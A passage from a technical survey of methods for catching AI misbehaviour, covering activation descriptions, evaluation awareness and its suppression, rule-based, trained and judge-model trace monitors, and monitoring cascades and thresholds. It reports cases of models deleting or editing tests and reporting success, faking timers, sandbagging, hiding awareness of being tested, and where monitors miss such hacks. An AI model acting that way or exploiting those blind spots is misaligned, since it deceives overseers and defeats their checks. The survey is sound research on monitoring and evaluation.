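where h̄ is the average activation and E denotes an average over many examples. Always guessing the average gives 0 and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The trained autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, so 20% to 40% of the variance was missing from the reconstruction.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true. The text is readable largely because the researchers first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude, and then penalised drift during reinforcement learning. The descriptions often contain invented details. For example, given a passage about a royal dynasty, a description might name a king whom the passage never mentions. The descriptions are usually right about the general theme, but a reader has to decide which parts to believe. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

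Researchers can test a description causally by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line suggested that the model was planning to use "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, changed related words to match, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two activations to the model's activation at that token. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, so a failed edit would not have shown that the description was wrong.

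Training data can provide a more independent check. Early checkpoints of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

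A case from Mythos Preview closely resembles the pricing example. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The descriptions referred to a possible penalty for deleting tests. Over about 10% of the tokens, they also referred to a grader, although the model's own text never mentioned grading.

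The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for knowingly breaking rules but none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer's descriptions and suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the relevant feature. That is plausible, but the verbalizer might have picked up the theme from the system prompt, which mentioned a reward for passing tests. Anthropic did not test whether the apparent awareness of a grader influenced the deletion.

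### Measuring unstated evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a good test of these methods because models often do not mention it. Anthropic looked for it in automated audits of Mythos Preview, in which another model plays out situations that might provoke misbehaviour. Anthropic removed transcripts whose scenarios openly mentioned testing or monitoring, and had a verbalizer describe the activation just before each of Mythos Preview's replies.

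In the audits, 83.0% of turns showed no sign of awareness, 9.4% showed ambiguous signs and 7.6% showed clear signs. In most of the clear cases, the model did not mention being aware. Some unstated awareness appeared in 28.7% of the audit conversations. It appeared in only seven of about 2,700 turns of ordinary coding work inside the company.

This contrast suggests that the verbalizer detected something real, although the audits involved much more dramatic situations than everyday coding. Anthropic acknowledges that false readings could be more common when real use involves high stakes. A supervised probe for evaluation awareness agreed only weakly with the verbalizer's descriptions.

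### Suppressing awareness and rerunning the tests

Measuring awareness does not show whether it changes the results. To find out, researchers can weaken its internal representation and run the same tests again. They compute a difference-of-means direction v from pairs of prompts that differ mainly in whether an agent recognises a test, and then change every activation h to

h′ = h − αv,

where α sets the strength. Heidari and colleagues use the same kind of steering, towards awareness as well as against it, on six open-weight models.

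Anthropic steered an early version of Mythos Preview with separate vectors for recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. It made each vector a tenth as long as the average activation in the middle layer, roughly the highest strength at which garbled or otherwise strange outputs remained negligible. Because any change to the activations might affect behaviour, it also steered with control vectors built from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing or monitoring, such as a train arriving and a train leaving.

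Suppression made the model mention testing less often and misbehave moderately more. Cooperation with human misuse rose most. Deception and cooperation with harmful system prompts rose less, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Suppression had little effect on power-seeking or self-preservation. Even with suppression, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

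One explanation is that the ordinary audits understated how readily the model would help with misuse in real life. Anthropic had found a similar pattern in Opus 4.6 and offered another explanation, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, in which case it would do the same with real requests. Suppressing the representation would then make the model worse at recognising misuse without making the test more realistic. A control vector built from sentences about trains cannot distinguish these explanations. One for general suspicion of the user would be more informative.

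### What later system cards add

Evaluation awareness remained a concern in Anthropic's later models. Anthropic reported significantly more stated awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. It also found significant rates of both evaluation awareness and reasoning about graders in Claude Mythos 5, some of it unstated.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a Claude-based investigator that read transcripts together with verbal descriptions of the model's activations, looking for places where the descriptions differed from what the model wrote or went beyond it. In some transcripts, the model apparently recognised a test without saying so and behaved well. In others, it apparently considered the environment fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. Awareness of being tested may therefore make a model look worse in tests as well as better.

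These transcripts cannot show how common either pattern is, because most came from an early version of the model and Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged them as concerning. The card's description of this work also does not mention a rerun with awareness suppressed.

For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had a judge model score each audit transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the descriptions connected awareness to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures are not comparable with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, which counts turns rather than transcripts and does not require a connection to a choice.

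cheema's main objection is that the card gives almost no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. This seems fair. A judge's opinion that awareness shaped a choice is much weaker evidence than a rerun in which the choice changes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

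### Why an unchanged result proves little

If the model behaves the same after suppression, it may still be aware of the test. If the direction for awareness is (1, 0) and an activation is (8, 3), subtracting 2 along that direction leaves (6, 3), which still points strongly towards awareness. A much higher strength could garble the output. Even reducing the first number to zero would not be enough if the second number also carried information about the test, and real activations have thousands of numbers that could carry it. The prompt also still contains every clue that gave the test away, so the model may recognise the test again and represent this in a form that the vector does not cover.

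A model that stops mentioning the test may still be aware of it. According to thezvi, steering Opus 4.6 reduced its stated awareness of being tested but had little effect on its unstated awareness.

To show that suppression worked, evaluators would need a measurement that wasn't used to build the vector, such as verbal descriptions of the model's activations at many tokens and layers. They should also try the same method on a model organism trained to behave well only when it recognises a test. An unchanged result on another model means very little unless suppression brings out the bad behaviour in the model organism. Even then, the other model may represent tests differently.

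## Reading traces of tool use

All the methods described so far need the model's activations. Many evaluators have only the trace, which they can check with fixed rules, small models trained on recorded runs, or judge models. Rules cost almost nothing to run, and judge models cost the most. Any of the three might catch the agent that edits the failing test, but each would miss some variations of this behavior.

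### Fixed rules

A rule matches something specific in the trace, such as a command, a file path or a network address. For the pricing example, a developer could write a rule that raises an alarm whenever the agent changes or deletes a file that was in the tests folder at the start of the run. The alarm would go off as soon as the agent changed 90 to 100.

Such a rule takes little compute and gives the same result every time. It is also easy to audit, because a reviewer can read it beforehand and see which command triggered it. But it would also fire if the user had asked for the test to be updated, or if the agent was only cleaning up, as Gemini apparently was when it deleted test scripts in *EvilGenie*. And it would miss an agent that left the test alone and made the program return 90 for this one order.

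Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, tested rules for detecting cheating on a simulated office task. An agent has to match four orders with their delivery records. It sees a score, the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. It can cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking an order complete without citing a delivery record for it. Two rules, one for each exploit, caught all 14 runs in which a small Llama agent tried either exploit, and flagged only one of 35 honest failures. This result is less impressive than it looks because the rules are nearly the same as the definitions Kezendirane used to label the runs.

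Nobody had listed the third exploit. Suppose the agent has finished two of the four orders, for a score of 2/4, or 50%. If it then adds and completes two easy orders that nobody asked for, its score rises to 4/6, or 67%. The rules flagged none of 30 scripted runs that used this exploit.

Rules work better when the developer has planted the exploit. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, built shortcuts into a benchmark of command-line tasks so that a program can identify the runs that take them. This gives a reliable count of those runs, but an agent that ignores the planted shortcuts may still cheat in another way.

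### Models trained on recorded runs

A developer can train a small model on past runs instead of listing forbidden actions. Some of these models are trained only on normal runs and learn to flag departures from them. Others learn from labelled examples of both normal and faulty runs.

Trajectory Guard belongs to the first group. Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, trained it on 5,752 good traces, each with a description of the task and a list of steps such as "check roaming charges". A language model turns the task and each step into vectors. One part of Trajectory Guard compresses the task's vector to 128 numbers. Another part, a recurrent network, reads the steps in order and compresses them to 128 numbers as well. A decoder then tries to reconstruct the steps from those numbers. Training minimises

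L = L_match + 0.5 × L_reconstruction.

The second term is the squared error of the reconstruction, which is low when the steps follow a familiar pattern. The first term compares the distance d between a task and its own steps with its distance from the steps of another task:

L_match = max(0, d(task, own steps) − d(task, other steps) + 1).

If the task's own steps are at a distance of 0.4 and another task's steps are at 0.9, the loss is 0.5. The loss reaches zero only when the other task's steps are at least 1 further away than the task's own. A trace therefore looks abnormal if its steps do not suit the task or come in a strange order.

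To test this, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three invalid steps into good traces, such as a search for new applications in the middle of a telephone customer's request. Trajectory Guard had a precision of 94% and a recall of 91%, for an F1 score of 0.92, where F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The test had 836 altered and 1,000 good traces, which implies that it flagged about 5% of the good ones. On validation data, training with only the matching term gave an F1 of 0.82, and with only the reconstruction term, 0.75. Scoring a trace took 32 milliseconds, compared with 557 to 735 milliseconds for judge models reached over the internet, the best of which had an F1 of 0.95. Trajectory Guard's F1 fell from 0.96 for traces of two to five steps to 0.87 for those with more than ten.

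Advani also reports a recall of 86% on RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 92% on 184 logs of failed multi-agent runs. These figures are hard to interpret because neither test included normal traces, so a detector that flags everything in an unfamiliar format would have scored 100%.

*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on both good and faulty traces to read an agent's reasoning, actions and results and report the first faulty step. To make the faulty traces, the researchers altered one step in each good trace and had a language model continue from there as if the error had really happened. This produced 31,742 faulty traces, each paired with its original. The faults included wrong reasoning or tool arguments, pointless loops, and carrying on when the task was finished or impossible.

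On held-out traces, TrajAD had a precision of 83% and a recall of 82%. Without fine-tuning, the same model had a recall of 69%. Fine-tuning helped more with finding the faulty step. TrajAD identified the step and described the error roughly as the label did for 54% of traces, compared with 6% for the original model. A version trained without any tasks set in simulated physical environments was almost as good at detection on those tasks as the fully trained version (macro-F1, an average over normal and faulty traces, of 83.1% against 83.8%), but it correctly located only 38% of errors, compared with 53%.

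Neither model is well suited to the pricing example. The agent opens the files, runs the test, edits a file and runs the test again, and an honest repair would follow the same steps. Trajectory Guard was tested on anomalies that did not belong in the task, but editing a test file is ordinary in a coding task. TrajAD was trained to detect mistakes and wasted effort, but the agent's shortcut is efficient and makes the test pass. Both models might still catch the cheat, but their scores don't show that they would.

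### How the test split changes the score

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) shows how much such scores depend on the choice of test data. It tests detectors on calls made through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The detectors receive each call's tool name, arguments and response, but not the agent's reasoning. Their main task is to separate 605 harmless sessions in RAS-Eval from 3,797 in which an attacker tampered with the arguments, the responses or both.

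Zavrak represented each session as a graph that linked two calls if one followed the other or reused its output. One set of detectors used only metadata (the tool's name, a number computed from the arguments, and the response's length). Another set used vectors representing the text of the arguments and responses. Zavrak split the sessions into training and test sets twice, once at random and once so that no task appeared in both sets. The AUROCs in the table are all for the same type of graph network.

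| Input | Random split | No shared tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Text of arguments and responses | 0.992 | 0.891 |

With a random split, the training data contain other sessions of the same task. Since each task uses its own few tools, a detector can score well by memorizing which combinations of tools usually appeared in attacked sessions. This doesn't help on a new task, where the metadata detector loses most of its advantage over chance. The Trajectory Guard and TrajAD papers tested on held-out traces, but apart from TrajAD's test on physical environments, many of those traces probably resemble tasks from training, so the papers' main scores may overstate how well the detectors would do on new kinds of work.

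The order of the calls mattered little. XGBoost reached an AUROC of 0.975 on unfamiliar tasks using only the average and maximum of the text vectors across each session, while the best graph network reached 0.917. Averages and maximums discard the order, so nearly all the useful information was in the calls' content. On a second dataset with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, no detector exceeded 0.784.

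The 0.975 may also be too high because all the attacked sessions came from one language model, whereas the harmless ones came from eight. A detector that reads text could partly have learned that model's style. Zavrak checked that the metadata did not reveal the model but could not rule out that the text did.

In one test run, the graph network caught 87% of sessions with tampering in both arguments and responses, but only 37% (21 of 57) of those where only an argument had changed. Zavrak suggests that this is because replacing one value barely changes the text vector. This is the most relevant result for the pricing example, because a cheat that differs from an honest repair only in a file path and a number could be just as hard to detect.

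### How a judge model reads a trace

A judge model can use the user's request to decide whether an action was acceptable. METR gives its judge part of the trace and asks whether the agent is trying to exploit the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. The prompt lists examples of cheating, such as changing the scoring script, skipping the required computation, or rewriting tests to make them easier to pass. It also lists actions that do not count as cheating, such as adding new tests or using approximations that the instructions allow. The judge outputs a reason and a score from 0 (definitely no cheating) to 10 (definitely cheating).

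In the pricing example, the judge would receive the request to fix the program, the failed repair and the command that changes 90 to 100. This sequence closely matches one of the listed examples, so it would probably get a high score. If the user had said that the discount no longer applied, the same command should get a low score.

METR uses a separate prompt for sandbagging. It covers deliberate mistakes and giving up early, but also any reasoning about whether the model is being tested or how hard it should try. A high score can therefore mean only that the model reasoned about whether it was being tested.

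The judge can also point to the evidence. In HackBench, a test described in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), every command in a trace has a number, and the judge returns the numbers of the commands that make up the hack, so a reviewer can go straight to them.

Long traces have to be split. METR divides them into chunks and repeats the first five messages in each, so that every chunk includes the task. Splitting also limits how much harmless text surrounds a suspicious action. Kezendirane cites an experiment by Martin and Roger in which strong judges missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. But a judge that reads one chunk cannot connect it with the others. If the user permits test edits in message 8 and the agent edits a test in message 60, the judge may receive the edit without the permission. More chunks also create more chances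 of a false alarm, as longer texts do for a probe with maximum pooling.

Evaluators can choose how many false alarms to accept by setting a threshold on a judge's score, but METR found that judges using a scale from 0 to 10 rarely gave scores between the extremes. This can leave no usable threshold, as when Nemotron-3 Ultra judged its own steps. METR also tried asking for several yes-or-no votes and using the share of yes votes as the score, but this cost more and worked no better.

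### METR's MALT dataset

METR built MALT to find out how reliable its judges are. The dataset contains 10,919 traces from 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. METR found 103 natural examples of reward hacking by looking at unusually high scores, searching for keywords such as "cheating" and "exploit", and using a model to classify traces. It found no natural examples of most kinds of sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks, imitate a weaker model and refuse for invented reasons, among other things. This produced 1,505 more traces. Because Claude often wrote that it had been told to behave this way, METR had another model edit those remarks out of the reasoning.

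The best judge, GPT-5, had an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a 5% false positive rate, which produces about as many false alarms as METR's staff can review during an evaluation, the best judges caught 87% of reward hacks and 78% of sandbagging runs. METR computed these results only on traces that people had reviewed.

Other details of the dataset also make the figures less certain. Hacks that stand out by their score or vocabulary are easier to find, so the 103 examples may also be easier than average for a judge to detect. According to METR's table of runs, 988 of the 1,014 reviewed harmless traces came from Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, while all the prompted sandbagging came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A trained detector could exploit that difference in style, but a prompted judge is less likely to because it has never seen the labels. Telling the judge which model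 had produced the trace made no difference. The test also left out traces with other kinds of misbehaviour. When METR put them back, performance dropped, especially for reward hacking, because the judges tended to confuse one kind of misbehaviour with another.

Judges sometimes missed obvious hacks. In one run, an agent that had to make a computation faster replaced the scoring program's clock function so that the measured time would be a thousandth of the real time. It also added a comment explaining the trick. The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored the run 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers. METR expects better prompts and more capable judges to fix many such failures.

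### Stronger judges and unfamiliar exploits

Kezendirane's experiment gives some support to METR's expectation. Two judges, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, read the same 60 runs of the order-matching task, with a list of the changes each action had caused. When given such tasks themselves, Llama completed only 2 of 10 and Gemini completed 9 of 10. One prompt listed the two known exploits as the only actions that counted as manipulation. A second prompt defined manipulation as anything that raises the score without real progress.

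| Reader | Exploits caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Two fixed rules | 14 | 1 |
| Llama, named exploits | 13 | 20 |
| Llama, general definition | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini, named exploits | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini, general definition | 9 | 1 |

Depending on the prompt, Llama either flagged far too much or missed most exploits. Gemini separated the two groups better with either prompt, but with only 14 exploits, the size of the difference is uncertain. The list of changes also did not help much. Without it, Gemini caught 11 exploits with the general definition and raised three false alarms.

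Gemini flagged none of 25 new runs in which the agent padded its list with extra orders, although a general definition should matter most for unlisted exploits like this one. Across the different prompts and inputs, 82 of its 100 explanations mentioned the extra orders, but it treated the runs as incomplete work. Given the full trace without the list of changes, Llama flagged all 25 runs and none of 25 honest failures that looked similar. However, all its explanations wrongly described the agent as removing orders rather than adding them. An evaluator could use such alarms but would have to ignore the explanations.

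All the padded runs came from a single script, and Gemini ran with minimal reasoning. A stronger judge might well identify how the extra orders affected the score. But a judge may describe an action correctly and still fail to recognise it as cheating, so results on known exploits may not carry over to new ones.

### Comparing several traces

A hack may be easier to recognise when compared with other runs of the same task. If five agents attempt the pricing repair, and four change the discount calculation while one changes the test, the change to the test is much more noticeable than it would be alone.

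*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tests how well language models detect reward hacks in coding traces. Its benchmark, TRACE, contains 517 coding conversations, 249 of them harmless, and covers 54 types of reward hack. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations and three software engineers checked them. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read each trace alone and 63% when it compared traces in groups.

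These percentages are macro-F1 scores, so 63% does not mean that the judge caught 63% of hacks. Random guessing would score about 50% on a dataset that is roughly half hacks, which makes 45% look very poor. Excessive caution about flagging traces explains at least some of the low scores. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, never flagged a harmless trace when it read traces one by one, but it missed most of the hacks. Its score rose by 34 percentage points when it could compare ten traces.

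When comparing traces in a group, all the judges were better at naming the type of hack when 90% of the traces were harmless than when 25% were. This could be a problem in training, where a successful hack tends to spread. Once the model edits the test in most attempts at the pricing task, the honest repair is the one that differs from the rest of the group.

Judges were good at detecting hacks with a recognisable form, such as modified tests, but poor at detecting those that depend on context, such as leaked information or misuse of a tool. They also trusted the people and agents in the trace too much. If the user accepted a bad solution, a judge often treated this as proof that nothing was wrong.

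### Reading actions only, or reasoning too

An evaluator can show the judge both the agent's reasoning and its actions, or only its actions. The reasoning may reveal the agent's plan, but it can also mislead the judge. METR found that seeing the reasoning makes little difference to catching reward hacking, but this is weak evidence because few of the hacks in MALT had visible reasoning to withhold from the judge.

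In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test and found a bigger effect. They told three models to look for ways to pass command-line tasks without solving them, and collected 3,632 successful hacks on 331 tasks. GPT-5.4 then judged three versions of these hacks alongside 2,352 honest solutions. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught 82% of the hacks when it saw everything, 62% when a language model had rewritten the agent's messages to remove mentions of hacking, and 44% when it saw only the tool calls and their results.

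The drop from 0.82 to 0.44 overstates the value of reasoning, because the first version also included the instruction to hack. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) point out in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* that this instruction had been removed from the other two. The second version is therefore a fairer starting point, but its reasoning had lost its most incriminating parts. The real effect is probably a drop to 0.44 from somewhere between 0.62 and 0.82. The honest runs also have the same average score in all three comparisons, so GPT-5.4 apparently scored them only once, with their reasoning included. A judge that never saw any reasoning might score them differently, which would change the threshold.

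Belenky and colleagues also used the same data to build a detector that needs much less compute. They trained a network of 14 million parameters to turn each trace into a vector of 128 numbers. The distance between two vectors is supposed to reflect differences in whether the model earned a reward, hacked, or was told to hack. A logistic regression on these vectors gives the probability of a hack. No task appeared in both the training and the test data.

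| Detector | Input | AUROC | Recall at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Everything, with the instruction to hack | 0.968 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | Rewritten reasoning and actions | 0.947 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | Actions only | 0.917 | 0.44 |
| Small network | Rewritten reasoning and actions | 0.947 | 0.83 |
| Small network | Actions only, after training with reasoning | 0.621 | 0.09 |
| Small network | Actions only, after training without reasoning | 0.763 | 0.23 |

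The test sets differ because Belenky and colleagues discarded about a third of the rewritten hacks, which still referred to the instruction. On 442 of the remaining runs, the small network caught 91% of hacks and GPT-5.4 caught 71%. The researchers estimate that the network costs about a ten-thousandth as much per trace as GPT-5.4, but their estimate compares the price of a GPT-5.4 call with the cost of a laptop's electricity and leaves out hardware and training.

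The network may also have scored highly partly because it learned to recognise rewritten text. A language model had rewritten the messages in all the hacks but in none of the honest runs. GPT-5.4 had not been trained on these data, so the comparison may favour the network. GPT-5.4 was clearly better when both were given only the actions, which avoids this problem. The network therefore looks useful for screening traces like those it was trained on, but it is not yet a substitute for a judge when the reasoning is missing.

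Without reasoning, the network relied mostly on commands that searched for or opened the grading files. The hacks it missed were mostly ordinary file browsing. The pricing agent might be one of these, because any honest repair would also begin by opening the failing test.

### What no trace reader can see

Some facts never enter the trace. In the pricing example, the trace shows the edit to the test but not which version the grader used. If the grader restored the original test before scoring the run, the edit did not affect the score. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) lists several such missing facts, including which files the agent could reach, how the system assembled the grader's input, and where the final reward came from. Tools can also do things they do not report, which only system-call records would reveal.

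Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that tried to alter stored build files during a theorem-proving task, gave up, and then submitted a proof that switched off one of the checker's safeguards. Both attempts look suspicious in the trace, but only the second reached the grader and earned the reward. BenchShield, which records events in the evaluation system itself, was 96% accurate at telling whether an agent had really used a weakness, while a detector that read only transcripts was 36% accurate. That comparison probably makes transcripts look worse than they are. People found at least one hack in 69% of the runs in the researchers' labelled collection, so if both accuracy figures come from those runs, calling every run a hack would have beaten the transcript detector.

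An agent can also hold back effort without commenting on it. One trace in MALT ends with the agent reporting that it could not reach the required accuracy, although it had used only half its tokens and other models had completed the task. The unused tokens suggest sandbagging, but an agent could avoid leaving that clue by using all its tokens on weak attempts. METR suggests comparing results across tasks and evaluations, because sandbagging may look harmless in any single trace. The 78% recall on MALT does not show how often such cases would be detected, since most of the sandbagging there came from a model that had been told to sandbag and often wrote down what it was doing.

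Finally, some of the model's reasoning never becomes text. When Claude Mythos Preview deleted a test file, verbal descriptions of its activations referred to a grader that it had not mentioned in writing. A judge could have caught the deletion from the trace, but other traces may contain no suspicious action. Suppose the pricing agent repairs the discount, notices a second bug, and leaves it unfixed without mentioning it. Its trace could be identical to that of an agent that never noticed the bug, in which case every rule, trained model and judge would have to give both runs the same score.

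## Setting alarm thresholds, coverage and cost

A judge model that catches 90% of bad traces and flags 1% of harmless ones would do better than most of the monitors described so far. Whether a developer could use it depends on how rare bad traces are and how many alarms people have time to read.

### A million traces, ten of them bad

Suppose a company's agents produce a million traces in a week, and in ten of them the agent cheats as the pricing agent did. With 90% recall, the monitor flags nine of the ten. With a 1% false positive rate, it also flags about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless traces. Its precision is

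9 / (9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.09%.

Reviewers would read about 1,100 harmless traces for every bad one. At five minutes per trace, reviewing the week's alarms would take 834 hours, or a full week's work for 21 people.

The monitor is still informative, because an alarm raises the odds that a trace is bad from about 1:100,000 to 90:100,000. This 90-fold increase is the recall divided by the false positive rate, 0.9 / 0.01. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to be 0.0009%.

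A higher threshold reduces false alarms but also recall, sometimes as steeply as it did for the *AgentDecept* probe. Developers therefore often keep the first threshold low and add a second stage that checks only the flagged traces. For example, the second stage might keep 90% of the true alarms and 0.5% of the false ones.

| | Bad traces flagged | Harmless traces flagged | Precision | Reading time |
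|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% | 834 hours |
| Both stages | 8.1 | 50 | 14% | 5 hours |
| Both stages, 60% coverage | 4.9 | 30 | 14% | 3 hours |

In the last row, the monitor covers 60% of the traces, and the number of bad traces it is expected to catch drops to about five of the ten. Precision stays the same because alarms on bad and harmless traces fall by the same proportion, so reviewers would not notice the drop from the alarms they read. The calculation assumes that bad traces are equally common in the monitored and unmonitored parts. If eight of the ten are in the unmonitored part, the monitor would catch only 1.6 on average.

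### Choosing a threshold

To set a threshold for a 1% false positive rate, a developer scores a large set of harmless traces and picks the score that 1% of them exceed. Stricter thresholds need far more data. If a monitor raises no false alarms on n harmless traces, its actual false positive rate could be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). To show that a single monitor would raise at most 50 false alarms per million traces, a developer would need to run it on about 60,000 harmless traces with no false alarms.

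Those traces also have to resemble real work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The researchers set one classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic it refused 0.038%. The refusal rate was lower than the target in this case, but it could equally have been higher.

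In a cascade, the two thresholds have different purposes. Cunningham and colleagues set the first so that the vast majority of known attacks reached the second stage, and set the second to limit refusals. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flagged exchange only goes on to another check.

### When both stages make the same mistakes

The 50 remaining false alarms in the table depend on the second stage rejecting 99.5% of the harmless traces that the first stage flagged, which are the ones that look most like cheating. If the developer instead measured the second stage's 0.5% false alarm rate on ordinary harmless traces, multiplying the two stages' rates is valid only if the stages make independent mistakes.

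At worst, both stages make the same mistakes. A second stage with a 0.5% false positive rate would flag 5,000 of the million traces if it read them all, and all 5,000 could be among the 10,000 that the first stage flagged. Reviewers would then get 5,000 false alarms rather than 50, and precision would be below 0.2%. This could happen if both stages flagged any edit to a test file and neither saw the user's message asking for the edit.

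If the second stage misses only the bad trace that the first stage missed, it catches the other nine, slightly more than the average of 8.1 when the stages miss traces independently. But when monitors share misses, the developer gains little from adding them in parallel. Two independent monitors with 90% recall, either of which can raise an alarm, would catch 9.9 of the ten bad traces on average, while two that miss the same trace would still catch nine.

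A developer should therefore test the second stage on traces that the first has flagged, and preferably base the two stages on different kinds of evidence. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe on Claude's activations with a smaller and a larger text classifier. On attempted attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than the smaller classifier's did. Pairing the larger classifier with the probe also let fewer attacks through than pairing it with the smaller classifier. Because these comparisons used attacks, they provide evidence about shared misses but little about shared false alarms.

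### How errors accumulate over a long run

The false positive rates above are per trace, but many monitors score each step of a run. If the false positive rate is 1% per step and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless run of 100 steps is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A million such runs would produce alarms on about 630,000 traces instead of 10,000. To keep false alarms to 1% of runs, the developer would need a false positive rate of about 0.01% per step.

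Errors are often not independent. Harmless runs average one false alarm each with or without this dependence, but if the alarms come in clusters of ten, only 10% of runs have any. Finding the share of runs affected requires measuring false alarms on whole runs.

Requiring several flagged steps before raising an alarm also reduces false alarms. With independent errors, only 8% of harmless runs would have three or more flagged steps. But the pricing agent needs only one command to change 90 to 100, so this rule could easily miss it. The rule suits behaviour that continues over many steps, which also gives a monitor more chances to detect it. If its misses are independent, a monitor that catches half of all bad steps has a 97% chance of catching at least one of five.

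### What a cascade costs

If the first stage costs c₁ per trace, the second costs c₂, and the first stage flags a share f of all traces, the average cost is

C = c₁ + f × c₂.

Suppose the first stage costs a tenth of a cent per trace and the second costs ten cents. Running the second stage on all million traces would cost $100,000. The cascade costs about $2,000, split evenly between the first stage and the second, which runs on only 1% of the traces. If the first threshold were loose enough to pass on 10%, the total would be $11,000.

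The formula closely matches the compute use that Cunningham and colleagues report. Both stages of their first cascade were language models that read the exchange between user and model. The first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic. Average compute was therefore about 0.33c₂ + 0.10c₂ = 0.43c₂. The first stage accounted for 77% of this, so passing on less traffic could not have saved much more.

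A linear probe on Claude's activations therefore replaced the first stage and took almost no compute. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so the average cost fell to roughly 0.055c₂, an eighth of the earlier figure.

The savings depend on the traffic as well as the design. On the researchers' test data, a similar cascade used a hundredth of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything, which implies that it sent about 1% of inputs to that stage. At the 5.5% seen in production, compute use falls by a factor of about 18.

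### How Constitutional Classifiers++ works

The probe scores a reply while Claude is still writing it, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful and a harmless reply can begin with the same words, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm for that shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. They averaged the token scores over windows of 16 tokens, and they weighted the loss at each position t by

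wₜ = e^(zₜ/τ) / Σ e^(z/τ),

where zₜ is the averaged score, the sum covers all positions in the exchange, and τ controls how unequal the weights are. With τ = 1, which they used, a position with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. Training therefore barely penalises a low score on the harmless opening of a harmful reply, but heavily penalises a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless one. Leaving out either change let more attacks through.

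If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The final score combines the two:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

For example, a probe score of 3 and a classifier score of −4 combine to give −0.15. The classifier score can largely offset the probe score but does not determine the result alone. By comparison, the Gemini cascade of Kramár and colleagues also uses the probe alone to decide the most suspicious cases.

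| System | Computing cost, relative to the previous generation | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation (separate input and output classifiers) | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then language model | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the computation the previous system used, not of the computation used to run Claude. Anthropic estimates that the new system adds about 1% more computation, compared with 23.7% for the original version of these classifiers.

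The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which the system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything. Some of the flagged exchanges were presumably harmful, so at most 500 in a million exchanges were false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues compare this rate with 0.38% for the original version. The table shows a smaller improvement over the previous generation, and the cascade of two language models refused slightly less often than the final system.

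In tests by people paid to defeat the safeguards, the final system had the lowest rate of serious failures, with one in about 198,000 attempts. Because that rate rests on a single failure, its lead over the other cascade could be chance. Developers would have to measure the flagged share and the recall again for reward hacking.

### Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents

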